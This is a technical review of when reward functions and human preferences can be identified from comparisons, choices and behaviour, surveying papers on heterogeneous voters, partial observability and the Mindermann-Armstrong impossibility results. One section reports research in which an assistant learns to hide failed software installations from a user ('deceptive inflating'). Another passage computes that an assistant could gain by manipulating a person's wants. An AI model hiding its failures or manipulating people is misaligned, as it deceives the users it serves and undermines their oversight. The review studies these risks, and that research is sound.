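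Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two options on objective $i$, and $\bar\delta$ the average of these differences. The model gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. Preferring an option depends on the sum of the differences, and "equally good" has a constant score. The score for "incomparable" is

$$c\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}+b,$$

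so this answer becomes more likely when the objectives pull in different directions.

Engineers often discard comparisons that people decline to settle. In this model, declining is the only answer that gives information about the separate objectives. Once those answers are discarded, the probabilities of the other three depend only on the sum of the objectives.

Recovering the sum is a linear problem with one unknown weight for each of $k$ features. The conflict between objectives enters the model through a sum of squares, a quadratic function of the features with $k(k+1)/2$ coefficients, like the cost matrix in Kalman's problem. The identification theorem therefore assumes at least $k(k+1)/2$ distinct feature differences, which is 55 for ten features and 500,500 for a thousand. To separate the person's general readiness to say "incomparable" from the effect of conflict, the data must also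 include one feature difference that is a multiple of another but not its exact reverse.

Under these conditions, unlimited answers determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, they also determine the separate values, except for which objective is which and how large the conflicts are. The size of the conflicts cannot be determined because doubling the conflicts and halving $c$ does not change any answer.

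With three or more objectives, infinitely many reward functions fit. Suppose one route beats another by 2 on speed but loses by 1 on safety and 1 on scenery. The differences add up to 0 and their squares add up to 6. A route that ties on speed, wins by 1.73 on safety and loses by 1.73 on scenery has the same two totals, so it would get the same answers. A rotation turns the first set of differences into the second. If the learner applies that rotation to every comparison, it gets a different reward function that fits all the data equally well.

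A plan that maximises the sum is best under all of these reward functions, but an assistant cannot learn from the answers how much safety a particular plan gives up.

### Pooled answers from people who disagree

The models so far can describe disagreement without identifying who disagrees with whom. Suppose the staff of two offices vote between pairs of the lunches A, B and C, always choosing the one they prefer. In the north office, half the staff rank them ABC and half CBA. In the south office, half rank them BCA and half ACB.

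| | A over B | A over C | B over C | Choice from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North office | 50% | 50% | 50% | A 50%, C 50% |
| South office | 50% | 50% | 50% | A 50%, B 50% |
| Staff who choose at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% each |

Anonymous votes on pairs cannot distinguish the offices from each other or from a group with no preferences. A Bradley-Terry model would give the lunches equal rewards in every case and predict that a third of the staff would choose each one when offered all three. But nobody in the north office would choose B, and nobody in the south office would choose C. A caterer who can deliver only one kind of lunch to each office and wants to avoid anyone's last choice should bring B to the north office and C to the south.

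The problem remains when choices are noisy. Chidambaram and colleagues consider a population in which half the people have feature weights $w$ and half have $-w$. If one group chooses an option with probability $p$, the other chooses it with probability $1-p$, so the pooled votes split evenly on every comparison, whatever $w$ is. Strong disagreement about long answers would look the same as general indifference to length.

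Pooling can also hide which option is better on average. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit of reward and 30% prefer B to A by 4 units. With Bradley-Terry noise, A wins about 52% of the votes, although B's average reward is higher by 0.5. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. It also examines *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. The resulting policy follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others.

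Asking the same person again supplies some of the missing information. In this example, about 37% of people would choose A twice in a row, compared with only 27% if everyone had the same 52% chance of choosing it. The calculation assumes, as *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) also does, that people answer afresh each time rather than repeating themselves. Repeats are rare in practice. The same paper cites a collection of 240,000 votes on language models from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each.

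Forced choices add another ambiguity. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that a split vote may reflect lasting differences between people, or may come from people who would have answered something other than A or B if the form had allowed it.

### Choices among three options

The offices differ as soon as people choose from all three lunches. The same is true when choices are noisy. Take three responses that are short, medium and long, and let half the population have a weight of $w$ on length and half $-w$. Counting length as −1, 0 and 1, the share who choose the medium response is

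$$\frac{1}{e^{w}+1+e^{-w}}.$$

This is 33% when nobody cares about length, 24% when $w=1$ and 5% when $w=3$. Votes on pairs are even in all three cases.

To see why a third option helps in general, consider options that are nearly identical. If one has slightly more of a feature than its only rival, by an amount $x$, a person with weight $w$ chooses it with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{wx}{4}-\frac{(wx)^3}{48}+\dots$$

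Averaging over the population reveals the averages of $w$, $w^3$ and other odd powers, but never of $w^2$, which an analyst needs to calculate how much people differ. If there are two identical rivals instead of one, the probability becomes

$$\frac13+\frac{2wx}{9}+\frac{(wx)^2}{27}+\dots$$

and the average of $w^2$ appears.

Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem that Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of features and that each person chooses by the softmax rule. With at least three options, one choice from each of infinitely many people then determines the whole distribution of weights, if the features vary freely in every direction around zero and the weights are independent of which options a person sees. Extreme weights must also be rare enough for the distribution to be determined by its moments (the averages of the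 weights' powers).

The requirement that the options people see be unrelated to their tastes is met when a company assigns prompts at random. It isn't met when users write their own prompts, since someone who asks for legal advice may want a different kind of answer from someone who asks for a poem.

Pairs are more informative than the example of opposite groups suggests, because an analyst can learn from them how many more people hold each set of weights than hold its opposite. If the analyst knows that everyone wants more accuracy and that people differ only in how much they want it, then no two people hold opposite weights. Pairs then determine the whole distribution, under the theorem's other conditions. So an analyst needs the third option mainly for features that some people like and others dislike.

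Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users who each made a single choice, picking the phrase that matched their personality. Two of the three personality types were exact opposites. The learner sorted users into groups and trained a language model for each. When users chose among three phrases instead of two, accuracy in predicting preferences rose from 52% and 55% to 58% for the two opposed types, and fell from 65% to 63% for the third. Models trained on large amounts of data with the types known reached 71% to 77%. The gain for the opposed types is modest but in the direction the theory predicts. It may partly reflect the fact that a choice among three carries more information than a choice between two, even when both identify the preferences.

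A related result concerns correlated tastes, such as whether people who like one spicy dish tend to like another. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that people's rewards for $n$ options follow a joint normal distribution. For three options, four numbers describe the averages and correlations once the analyst fixes the level and scale. Choices between pairs give only three frequencies, and choices from all three options give two more. They prove that with more than two options, choices between pairs always leave infinitely many distributions possible, while choices from every set of three leave exactly one.

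Larger menus do not always make preferences recoverable. When a population consists of two equally large groups of softmax choosers, choices among three fixed items identify the groups. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) notes that there is no such guarantee when the groups can be of any size.

If people can hold any ranking, even their choices from every possible menu may not reveal how many people hold each one. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, discuss an example that Peter Fishburn published in 1998. In one population, half the people rank four items ABCD and half BADC. In another, half rank them ABDC and half BACD. Both populations make the same choices from every menu. The data show that half the people prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, but not whether they are the same people, because nobody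 picks C or D while A or B is available. Caradonna and Turansick prove that all the ambiguity in such data comes from repeated exchanges of this kind, in which people who agree on the set of top items trade their orderings of the rest. Asking each person about both pairs would distinguish Fishburn's two populations.

### Types of chooser

An analyst may care less about exact rankings than about how many people of each kind there are. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, ask when the overall share of each option reveals this. Let $p$ be the list of observed shares, $\pi$ the unknown proportions of the types, and $M$ a table of how often each type chooses each option. Then

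$$p=M\pi.$$

The condition depends only on which types could ever choose which options. It must be possible to assign each type a different option that it might choose. If such a matching exists, the equation has a single solution for almost every table $M$ that fits this pattern of possible choices. Otherwise, the proportions can never be recovered from the shares.

Suppose a canteen serves lentils, fish and steak. Vegans eat only lentils, pescatarians eat lentils or fish, and omnivores eat anything. Matching vegans to lentils, pescatarians to fish and omnivores to steak satisfies the condition. Because no other matching is possible, every table with this pattern has a single solution, not just almost every one. Suppose instead that people who always take the cheapest dish, lentils, replace the pescatarians. They and the vegans both eat only lentils, so no matching exists, and nobody can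 work out from the canteen's sales how many of each there are.

Even when $\pi$ has a single solution, that solution depends on the numbers in $M$. If steak makes up 20% of sales and omnivores choose it half the time, omnivores are 40% of the diners. If they choose it 80% of the time, they are 25%. Both versions of $M$ fit the same sales figures, so one set of figures is not enough to tell which is right. Kops and colleagues also give conditions under which choices on several occasions identify both the proportions and the behaviour of each type.

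A table whose columns happen to be identical can also meet the condition. If two types might each choose either of two dishes, a matching exists, but nobody can count the types if both choose each dish at the same rate. In all these results, differences between people can be detected only if they lead to different behaviour.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A person who compares two courses of action may not know what either one involved. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software by running commands. If the installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message on the screen or redirect it so that the user sees nothing. A user who sees no message cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never attempted the installation.

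Lang and colleagues describe the user's beliefs with a matrix $B$. It has a row for each thing the user might see and a column for each course of events, and the entries are the probabilities the user assigns. If $G$ lists the true total reward of each course of events, the user values an observation $o$ at $(BG)(o)$, the average reward she expects given what she saw. She then compares observations with Bradley-Terry noise:

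$$P(o \text{ preferred to } o')=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,[(BG)(o)-(BG)(o')]\big)}.$$

Suppose an untouched computer is worth 4 more to her than a visible error, and a hidden failure is worth 1 less. When the screen is blank, she thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure. She therefore values a blank screen at $0.8\times4+0.2\times(-1)=3$ more than an error message and prefers it 95% of the time.

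A learner that ignores the limits of the user's view will give every blank screen a reward of 3, even when the screen hides a failure. After a failed installation, an assistant trained on that reward gains 3 by hiding the error, although the user loses 1. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflating*, in which a policy makes people overestimate its results more than a reference policy does and looks at least as good to them. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which the assistant reduces people's underestimates in a way that leaves them worse off, for example by filling the screen with log messages they don't want. If a given course of events always produces the same observation, any suboptimal policy that this kind of training favours shows at least one of the two failures.

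A learner that knows the user's beliefs can do better, because it can treat them as coefficients. If $n$ is the value of an untouched computer and $h$ the value of a hidden failure, the blank screen gives

$$0.8n+0.2h=3.$$

The true values (4, −1) satisfy this equation, but so do (3, 3) and (2, 7). Under (2, 7), a hidden failure would be the best result. If the user has the same belief whenever the screen is blank, more comparisons only give the same equation again.

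Now suppose some blank screens appear at once and others after a long delay, and the delay itself does not matter to her. She still assigns a 20% chance of a hidden failure to the quick ones but 60% to the slow ones. Her comparisons show that she values a slow blank screen at 1, which gives

$$0.4n+0.6h=1.$$

The two equations have one solution, $n=4$ and $h=-1$, so the learner can infer how bad hidden failures are even though the user never knowingly saw one.

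In general, two lists of total rewards fit the same comparisons when the user expects the same difference between them whatever she observes. The comparisons therefore determine total rewards up to a constant when constant differences are the only such differences a reward function can produce. Lang and colleagues report examples where this happens, and others where the ambiguity remains and a plan that is best under a reward function fitting the comparisons can be arbitrarily bad for the user.

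They also find that, in the examples where the ambiguity vanishes, small errors in the assumed beliefs have little effect on the result. If the learner in the installation example assumed the user's belief for quick blank screens was 25% instead of 20%, it would infer values of 4.4 and −1.3, and would still learn not to hide failures. But the learner needs a reasonable estimate of what she believes about events she cannot see, which her comparisons alone do not provide.

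### Uncertainty that reveals preferences

The slow blank screen helped because the user's uncertainty varied in a way the learner knew. Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell proved in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that choices under uncertainty can reveal more about preferences than choices under certainty, even when the person never makes a mistake.

A doctor decides whether to treat patients for an infection. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of $c$ and failing to treat an infected one incurs a loss of $1-c$, where $c$ is between 0 and 1 and describes how the doctor weighs the two mistakes. If a patient has probability $q$ of being infected, the expected loss is $(1-q)c$ with treatment and $q(1-c)$ without it. The doctor should therefore treat exactly when $q>c$.

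If a perfect test makes every $q$ either 0 or 1, the doctor treats all the infected patients and none of the healthy ones. She would do this for any value of $c$, so the record contains no information about how she weighs the two mistakes. Without the test, she might treat a patient with a 12% chance of infection but not one with an 8% chance. Then $c$ lies between 0.08 and 0.12, and she considers a missed infection between 7 and 12 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

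By the argument about room temperatures in the previous section, decisions about 370 or so patients are enough to locate $c$ to within 0.01 with 95% confidence if the values of $q$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If no patients have a probability near $c$, more data will not locate it this precisely.

As in the experiments with gambles, the observer must know the probabilities and the doctor must judge them correctly. Suppose she thinks every small risk is twice as large as it is, and considers a missed infection 9 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. She will start treating at a true risk of 5%, which she takes to be 10%. An observer who assumes that she judges risks correctly will conclude that she considers a missed infection 19 times as bad.

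## Mathematical results: when the choice rule is unknown

The observer who misread the doctor had assumed the wrong choice rule. Inferring both her choice rule and her preferences from her behaviour does not solve this problem without further assumptions, as Mindermann and Armstrong show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Even if the observer knows what a person would do in every situation, every reward function fits that behaviour under some choice rule.

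### One policy, every reward function

Mindermann and Armstrong call the choice rule a *planner*. It takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. The planner $p$ covers everything between what a person wants and what they do, including foresight, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The observer knows the environment and the policy exactly, and looks for a *compatible* pair, meaning a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy.

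Every reward function $R$ belongs to some compatible pair, because we can let $p$ be the rule that returns $\pi$ for every reward function. Then $p(R)=\pi$. Behaviour therefore restricts the combination of rule and reward, but not the reward alone.

The same ambiguity arises in a game of poker, so it isn't peculiar to this rule, which may look like a trick because nobody believes that people act without regard to what they want. Alice and Bob are in the last round, and Alice holds four tens. She loses only if Bob has the two cards he needs for a straight flush. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice can call or fold. Suppose the pot is £100, calling costs £50, and she thinks Bob has the winning cards with probability $q$. Calling then gains her $100-150q$ pounds on average, which is positive if $q$ is below 2/3.

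Alice may want the money, or she may be more interested in Bob and hope that winning will put him in a good mood for the rest of the evening.

| | Thinks Bob has the weaker hand | Thinks Bob has the stronger hand |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win the money | Call | Fold |
| Wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

If she calls, the observer can rule out two of the four combinations of motive and belief, but both motives and both beliefs remain possible. Her earlier hands may not help, since she might have played hard all evening so that Bob would enjoy beating a good opponent. If she could also raise, the observer could distinguish some of the cases, but would also have to consider what she thinks Bob would do after a raise. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the belief part of this problem. It treats an agent's whole model of the world as partially identifiable and examines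 which actions the agent might still take in a new situation.

### How much an assistant could lose

Armstrong and Mindermann's *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, proves that when an assistant doesn't know what someone wants, no plan is very safe. The *regret* of a plan is how much less total reward it earns than the best plan. For every plan, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any plan under any reward function.

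For a reward function $R$, let $V^*_R$ be the total reward of the best plan. The worst plan for $R$ is the best plan for $-R$, so its total under $R$ is $-V^*_{-R}$, and the gap between best and worst is $V^*_R+V^*_{-R}$. Let $D$ be the largest such gap over all reward functions, and suppose $R$ attains it. If a plan's total under $R$ is in the lower half of the range, its regret is at least $D/2$. If its total is in the upper half, replacing $R$ with $-R$ reverses the ranking of the plans, so the plan is now in the lower half and its regret is again at least $D/2$. Both $R$ and $-R$ are compatible with the person's behaviour, so watching the person does not lower the bound.

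Suppose an assistant must choose one of two roads for the commuter, who might value each at anything from −1 to 1. Whichever road it picks, the regret could be as high as 2. If it tosses a coin, the average regret is at most 1, and the theorem implies that no other method has a better guarantee.

A reviewer of the 2018 paper for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it, pointed out that Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound in 2017 for agents that observe a corrupted version of their reward. The bound describes only the worst case. An observer who has reason to think some reward functions are more likely than others can expect to do better, but that reason must come from something other than the behaviour.

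Armstrong and Mindermann also apply their model to manipulation. Suppose an assistant can change how a person acts, through propaganda or drugs. The resulting behaviour could come from a person whose wants have not changed but who no longer acts on them, or from a rational person who has different wants in the situations where the assistant has intervened. Suppose also that fully meeting the person's present goals is worth 10, and that the assistant could instead make them pursue something easy, which would be worth 100 if they really wanted it and 9 if their wants have not changed. An assistant that gives the second explanation a probability of only 2% expects $0.02\times100+0.98\times9=10.82$ from manipulating the person, compared with 10 from leaving them alone.

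### Why new environments do not help

When there were too few equations, a second environment could supply the missing ones. This worked in the closed-road example because the observer knew that the student's choices followed the softmax rule both before and after the closure.

If the rule is unknown, each new environment adds observations but also another unknown, which is what the rule does there. The observer can treat the open road and the closed road as a single larger environment whose state also records whether the road is open, and the theorem applies to it just as it did to the smaller one. A rule under which the student stays in the library 80% of the time before the closure and 62% afterwards, whatever she wants, fits both records with any reward function. The same construction works for a thousand environments. The leftover equations that let the observer test the softmax rule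 no longer help either, because no behaviour can contradict a rule that may take any form.

Mindermann and Armstrong therefore add a third kind of ambiguity to the representational and experimental kinds that Amin and Singh described. Unlike experimental ambiguity, it can remain after observation in any number of environments.

### Why simple explanations do not help either

Scientists usually avoid contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They show that some of the simplest compatible pairs are absurd, and give three examples.

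| Choice rule | Reward function | What it implies about the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the observed policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts by rote |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for others | She wants only to do exactly what she does |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for others | She always does what she hates most |

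A program for any compatible pair can be turned into a program for the policy by adding a short instruction to apply the rule to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair needs only the program for the policy and a few extra lines of code. Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour takes a million bits and these additions never take more than 100. Every compatible pair then needs at least 999,900 bits, and each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100.

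The same reasoning shows that simplicity cannot distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposite. For any choice rule $p$, define the reversed rule by $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R)=p(R)$, so the reversed rule and the reversed reward together produce the same behaviour as the original pair, and the program needs only two more minus signs. If an observer gave both versions equal weight, their rewards would average to zero and every plan would look equally good.

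Both results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program, so Mindermann and Armstrong assume a language that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in few symbols.

They also conjecture, on informal arguments, that the reasonable pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's aims and errors, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include that difference and many others. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and between individuals, and the same person's judgement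 can change after hearing an argument, so behaviour alone may not determine which account is reasonable.

The earlier version of the paper turns part of this into a theorem about how far each action falls short of the best immediate reward. This shortfall is always 0 under the first two degenerate pairs and always 1 under the third. Under a reasonable pair, the shortfalls would form a long, irregular table. If that table takes enough bits to describe even when the policy is given, the reasonable pair must be more complex than the degenerate ones. The NIPS reviewer called this condition a strong and unjustified assumption, but found the explanation in the authors' reply convincing.

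The informal arguments show that a reasonable account of human behaviour is complex, but the behaviour itself is complex too. If the brain produces behaviour by pursuing goals imperfectly, the shortest program for the behaviour might already contain the goals and the imperfections as separate parts. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the policy, and the conjecture would be false. Even so, the degenerate pairs would be only slightly longer than the policy, and the reversed pair would be almost exactly as long as the reasonable one. Simplicity would at best favour the right answer by a margin that depended on the choice of programming language.

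Other definitions of simplicity also allow degenerate pairs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the rule that ignores rewards, because that rule runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the rule and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but allows others that split the same program between the rule and the reward in any proportion.

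### Telling mistakes from aims

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues for a similar conclusion without a theorem. In his "easy goal inference problem", the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

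Christiano starts from the fact that machine learning improves a model by making it more accurate. A perfectly accurate model of a person lets a machine imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine needs a way to identify which parts of the behaviour were mistakes, and making the model more accurate doesn't provide one. This is why Christiano calls the model of errors "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains where people are nearly rational, such as driving to a destination, but doubts that they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

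*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a related point about the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that we treat things as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict what they will do. The description that best predicts a person's behaviour may not help someone who wants to satisfy that person's preferences.

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment for addiction existed. He may be in denial about the health risks, or think he would start again anyway. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in many hypothetical situations, yet most people would not conclude that an assistant should offer him cigarettes. Steinhardt and Evans argue that we reject the theory because of what we know about addiction, and that standard IRL would not find Bob's true values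 even with data from unlimited hypothetical situations.

They also describe errors that occur with ordinary amounts of data. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed will appear to enjoy walking if the observer assumes the person knew the opening hours. Someone who keeps forgetting a password will appear to enjoy resetting it.

Long-term plans cause a different problem. If a person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of the days. A model that has the right goal but makes small errors about the plan may be less accurate. An observer who picks the more accurate model will wrongly predict that the person would ignore a shortcut to the goal.

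In another example, a writer has nine days to finish a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit, and finishing brings a reward that falls slightly each day. A rational person would do the work at once or never. Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to a writer who waits until the last day. The first model assumes that she is rational apart from softmax noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finished, its estimate of how much she cared rose back to about where it had begun, because a high level of noise now explained the whole sequence. The second model allowed for her giving too much weight to immediate effort, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Both models received the same observations, so their results differed because of the choice rules each allowed.

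### Choosing from a short list of rules

The writer's case suggests that the observer should consider a few plausible choice rules and infer which one applies. Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in 2015 with simulated people choosing among vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. A person might be noisily rational, might give in to temptation without foreseeing it, or might foresee temptation and plan around it. Each kind could know which restaurants were open or be unsure, which gave six rules.

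Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the inference worked well because the list was short and contained no perverse rules. Even so, one result left open whether the person had a very high level of noise or did not foresee temptation, and high noise looks the same as a reward function that varies little between restaurants. The added assumption is that the person's real rule is on the list. New behaviour can refute this if no rule on the list fits, but it cannot show that the observer was right to leave out a rule that would have fitted equally well, such as the reverse of a listed rule.

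A list can also allow the rule to differ between situations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that a person attends to different features in a first demonstration and in a later one that targets particular features, while the reward stays the same. It sets the levels of attention using simulated human feedback, so the settings are only as realistic as the simulation. (Another approach is to learn the rule from tasks where the observer already knows the reward, on the assumption that the person uses the same rule elsewhere.)

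If the list of candidates is short enough, an experiment can sometimes tell them apart. Biechy, Li and colleagues study such a case in *From Observation to Intervention* (2026). A user repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds or fails at a fixed rate, and learns from the results. The observer sees only the choices. Suppose two options succeed 60% and 20% of the time, but the user mistakes one success in ten for a failure and three failures in ten for successes. The options then appear to succeed 66% and 42% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeed at those rates would make choices with exactly the same probabilities, so the observer can't distinguish the two users by watching, however long they watch.

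Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. Biechy and colleagues consider a user who is nearly certain that an option is good and therefore explains away almost every failure. If the observer makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will abandon it, while the biased user will probably stay with it. After enough forced failures, the observer can tell the two apart from a single choice, with as small a chance of error as the observer likes, provided the user was confident enough at the start.

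The test assumes that the user wants only successes. A user who enjoyed the option for some other reason would also keep choosing it, and the observer would wrongly diagnose a bias. The test also misses some fixed biases. If a user recognises every failure but overlooks some successes, forced failures affect that user in the same way as an unbiased user.

### Stating what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which favour one compatible pair over another even though both produce the same behaviour. By definition, no observation of behaviour can establish them. In their example, a contestant in a spelling competition has to spell "normative". He says "N, O, A", swears, calls himself an idiot and looks at his feet. To an observer with no normative assumptions, the swearing and the embarrassment are just further actions to explain.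 An observer who assumes that embarrassment usually follows a failure to get what one wanted can conclude that he was trying to spell the word correctly. Simplicity helps at this point, because it is simpler to suppose that embarrassment means much the same thing on most occasions.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers how many such assumptions a learner would need. In his optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the learner works out the general distinction. It can then use psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels as evidence about preferences, where before it could treat them only as records of what people had written. In his pessimistic scenario, the distinction is too irregular to learn from a few examples. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. The learner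 would then make large errors wherever it had no labels, and greater intelligence would not correct them.

An experimenter can test which scenario is closer to the truth by withholding some labelled examples and checking whether the learner classifies them as people do. A good result would show that the learner had captured people's judgements about mistakes, but not that those judgements were correct. Where people disagree about what is rational, as they do in some well-known choices between gambles, there is no agreed label to test against.

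### Asking people

If we infer preferences by asking Alice whether she wanted to win, or Bob the smoker whether he would rather quit, we must also assume that they know the answer and report it honestly. Alice has good reasons to hide both her poker strategy and her interest in her opponent. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook many of their own biases. In their model, an answer is another action, so a rule that makes Bob say "I want to quit" regardless of what he wants is compatible with any reward function.

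The observer can check some answers. If a walker says she thought the café was open, the observer can find out whether she had seen a notice saying it was closed. The observer could also pay people for accurate reports of what they expect to happen, though this works only if they want the money.

Sammy Martin, a reader of Armstrong's essay, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. The same preferences are supposed to lie behind both, with different biases, so any discrepancy must come from bias. In the simplest version, let $u$ be how much Bob really values a cigarette, $a$ the bias in his actions and $b$ the bias in his approval. The observer can estimate $u+a$ from what he does and $u+b$ from what he approves of. Suppose these are 2 and −3. Then $a-b=5$, but $u$ is still undetermined, because there are three unknowns and only two equations. If his approval is unbiased,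 he dislikes smoking and $u=-3$. If he smokes because he likes it and disapproves only to please his doctor, $u=2$.

Martin accepts that the observer would still need to be told what counts as a bias, but hopes that fewer examples would be enough. Steinhardt and Evans mention a related proposal to rely on choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. An experimenter can measure whether such choices differ from quick ones and whether they are more stable, but would have to assume that they are closer to the person's values.

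### Looking inside the brain

All these methods use behaviour, including speech. An observer who could also see how the brain produces the behaviour would have more evidence. In a second essay, *Learning human preferences: black-box, white-box, and structured white-box access*, Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access. With *black-box* access, the observer knows only what the agent does in each situation. *White-box* access adds the algorithm that produces the behaviour, and *structured white-box* access adds labels showing which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions.

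Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, and many sets of labels fit the same algorithm. An observer could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the wiring diagram. They could also label almost the whole brain as the part that selects actions, and reduce beliefs and preferences to wires that pass signals along. This second labelling is another form of the choice rule that ignores rewards. It is also simpler than a sensible labelling, because it requires no detail about the boundaries between parts.

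Armstrong proposes adding assumptions about how the parts behave, for example that new information changes preferences more slowly than beliefs. With enough access to the brain, a neuroscientist could measure how quickly each part changes and reject labels that violate this assumption. But a slow-changing part might hold Bob's smoking habit rather than anything he values.

Readers of the essay disagreed about whether the brain contains anything that could be labelled as preferences. One suggested that preferences might be something observers compute from the whole system rather than a component of it. Another argued that separating preferences from everything else often makes behaviour easier to describe. For example, when hockey teams change ends between periods, an observer only has to update which goal each team is attacking, because the players' skills stay the same.

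This suggests an experiment in which one part of a system is changed. If the change redirects the system's behaviour towards a new target and leaves its abilities intact, there is good reason to think that the part represents the target. But the experiment would not settle the sign of the reward. Suppose an observer believed that each team hated scoring and always did what it hated most. When the teams switched ends, that observer would also have to change only one part of the description.

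## Theory and simulation: how errors in the choice rule distort the result

Most observers know something, but not everything, about how people choose. They know less than the identification theorems assume, but more than in the impossibility theorem of Mindermann and Armstrong, where the choice rule could be anything. It therefore matters whether a small mistake in the assumed choice rule causes only a small mistake in the inferred reward.

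Researchers can test this by simulation, generating behaviour with one choice rule and inferring the reward with another.

One such test can be done by hand. The commuter prefers one of two roads by an amount $w$, and the learner assumes the softmax rule with $\lambda=1$. In fact, on one trip in twenty she isn't paying attention and picks a road at random. These lapses barely affect the estimate of a weak preference but substantially lower the estimate of a strong one. If $w=1$, she takes the better road on 72% of trips instead of 73%, and the learner infers a preference of 0.94. If $w=6$, she takes it on 97.3% of trips instead of 99.8%, and the learner infers 3.57. However strong her preference is, the learner will never infer more than 3.66.

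### A tiny error that ruins the inference

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how badly a small error in the model of human choice can distort the inferred reward. In a version of their example, a person picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and receives the reward $a^{\theta}(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, which is highest when $a = \theta$. If she picks 0.99, a learner that assumes the softmax rule infers that $\theta$ is near 1.

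Her real $\theta$ is near 0, but she has a quirk found only in people with such a low $\theta$. She is a billion times more likely than the softmax rule predicts to pick a number in a narrow band around 0.99. If the band is a trillionth wide, the quirk affects fewer than one choice in a thousand, so the softmax rule describes her almost perfectly. Yet a learner that modelled the quirk would treat the choice of 0.99 as overwhelming evidence that $\theta$ is near 0.

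Hong and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small difference between the real choice rule and the assumed one can make the squared error in the inferred reward exceed half of its largest possible value. This holds for any record of continuous actions and any assumed rule.

They consider this unlikely in practice, because the construction places the quirk exactly where the observed actions fell. A thousand choices by the same person would probably include the quirk at most once, and the rest would suggest a low $\theta$.

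### When the error stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues also give a condition that rules out such cases. They measure the error in the choice rule by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* $D$. This is the average, over the person's actions, of the logarithm of each action's real probability divided by the probability the model gives it under the true reward. It is zero if the model is exactly right. If $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, their bound is

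$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D.$$

The constant $c$ describes how sharply the fit worsens as the parameter moves away from its best value. Under the true reward, the model fits the person's choices worse than their real choice rule does, by an average of $D$ per choice. With unlimited data, the learned reward is the one that fits best. No reward can make the model fit better than the real rule, so the learned reward improves on the true reward's fit by at most $D$. If the fit always worsens by at least $cd^2/2$ at a distance $d$ from the best value, then the squared distance between the true and learned values is at most $2D/c$.

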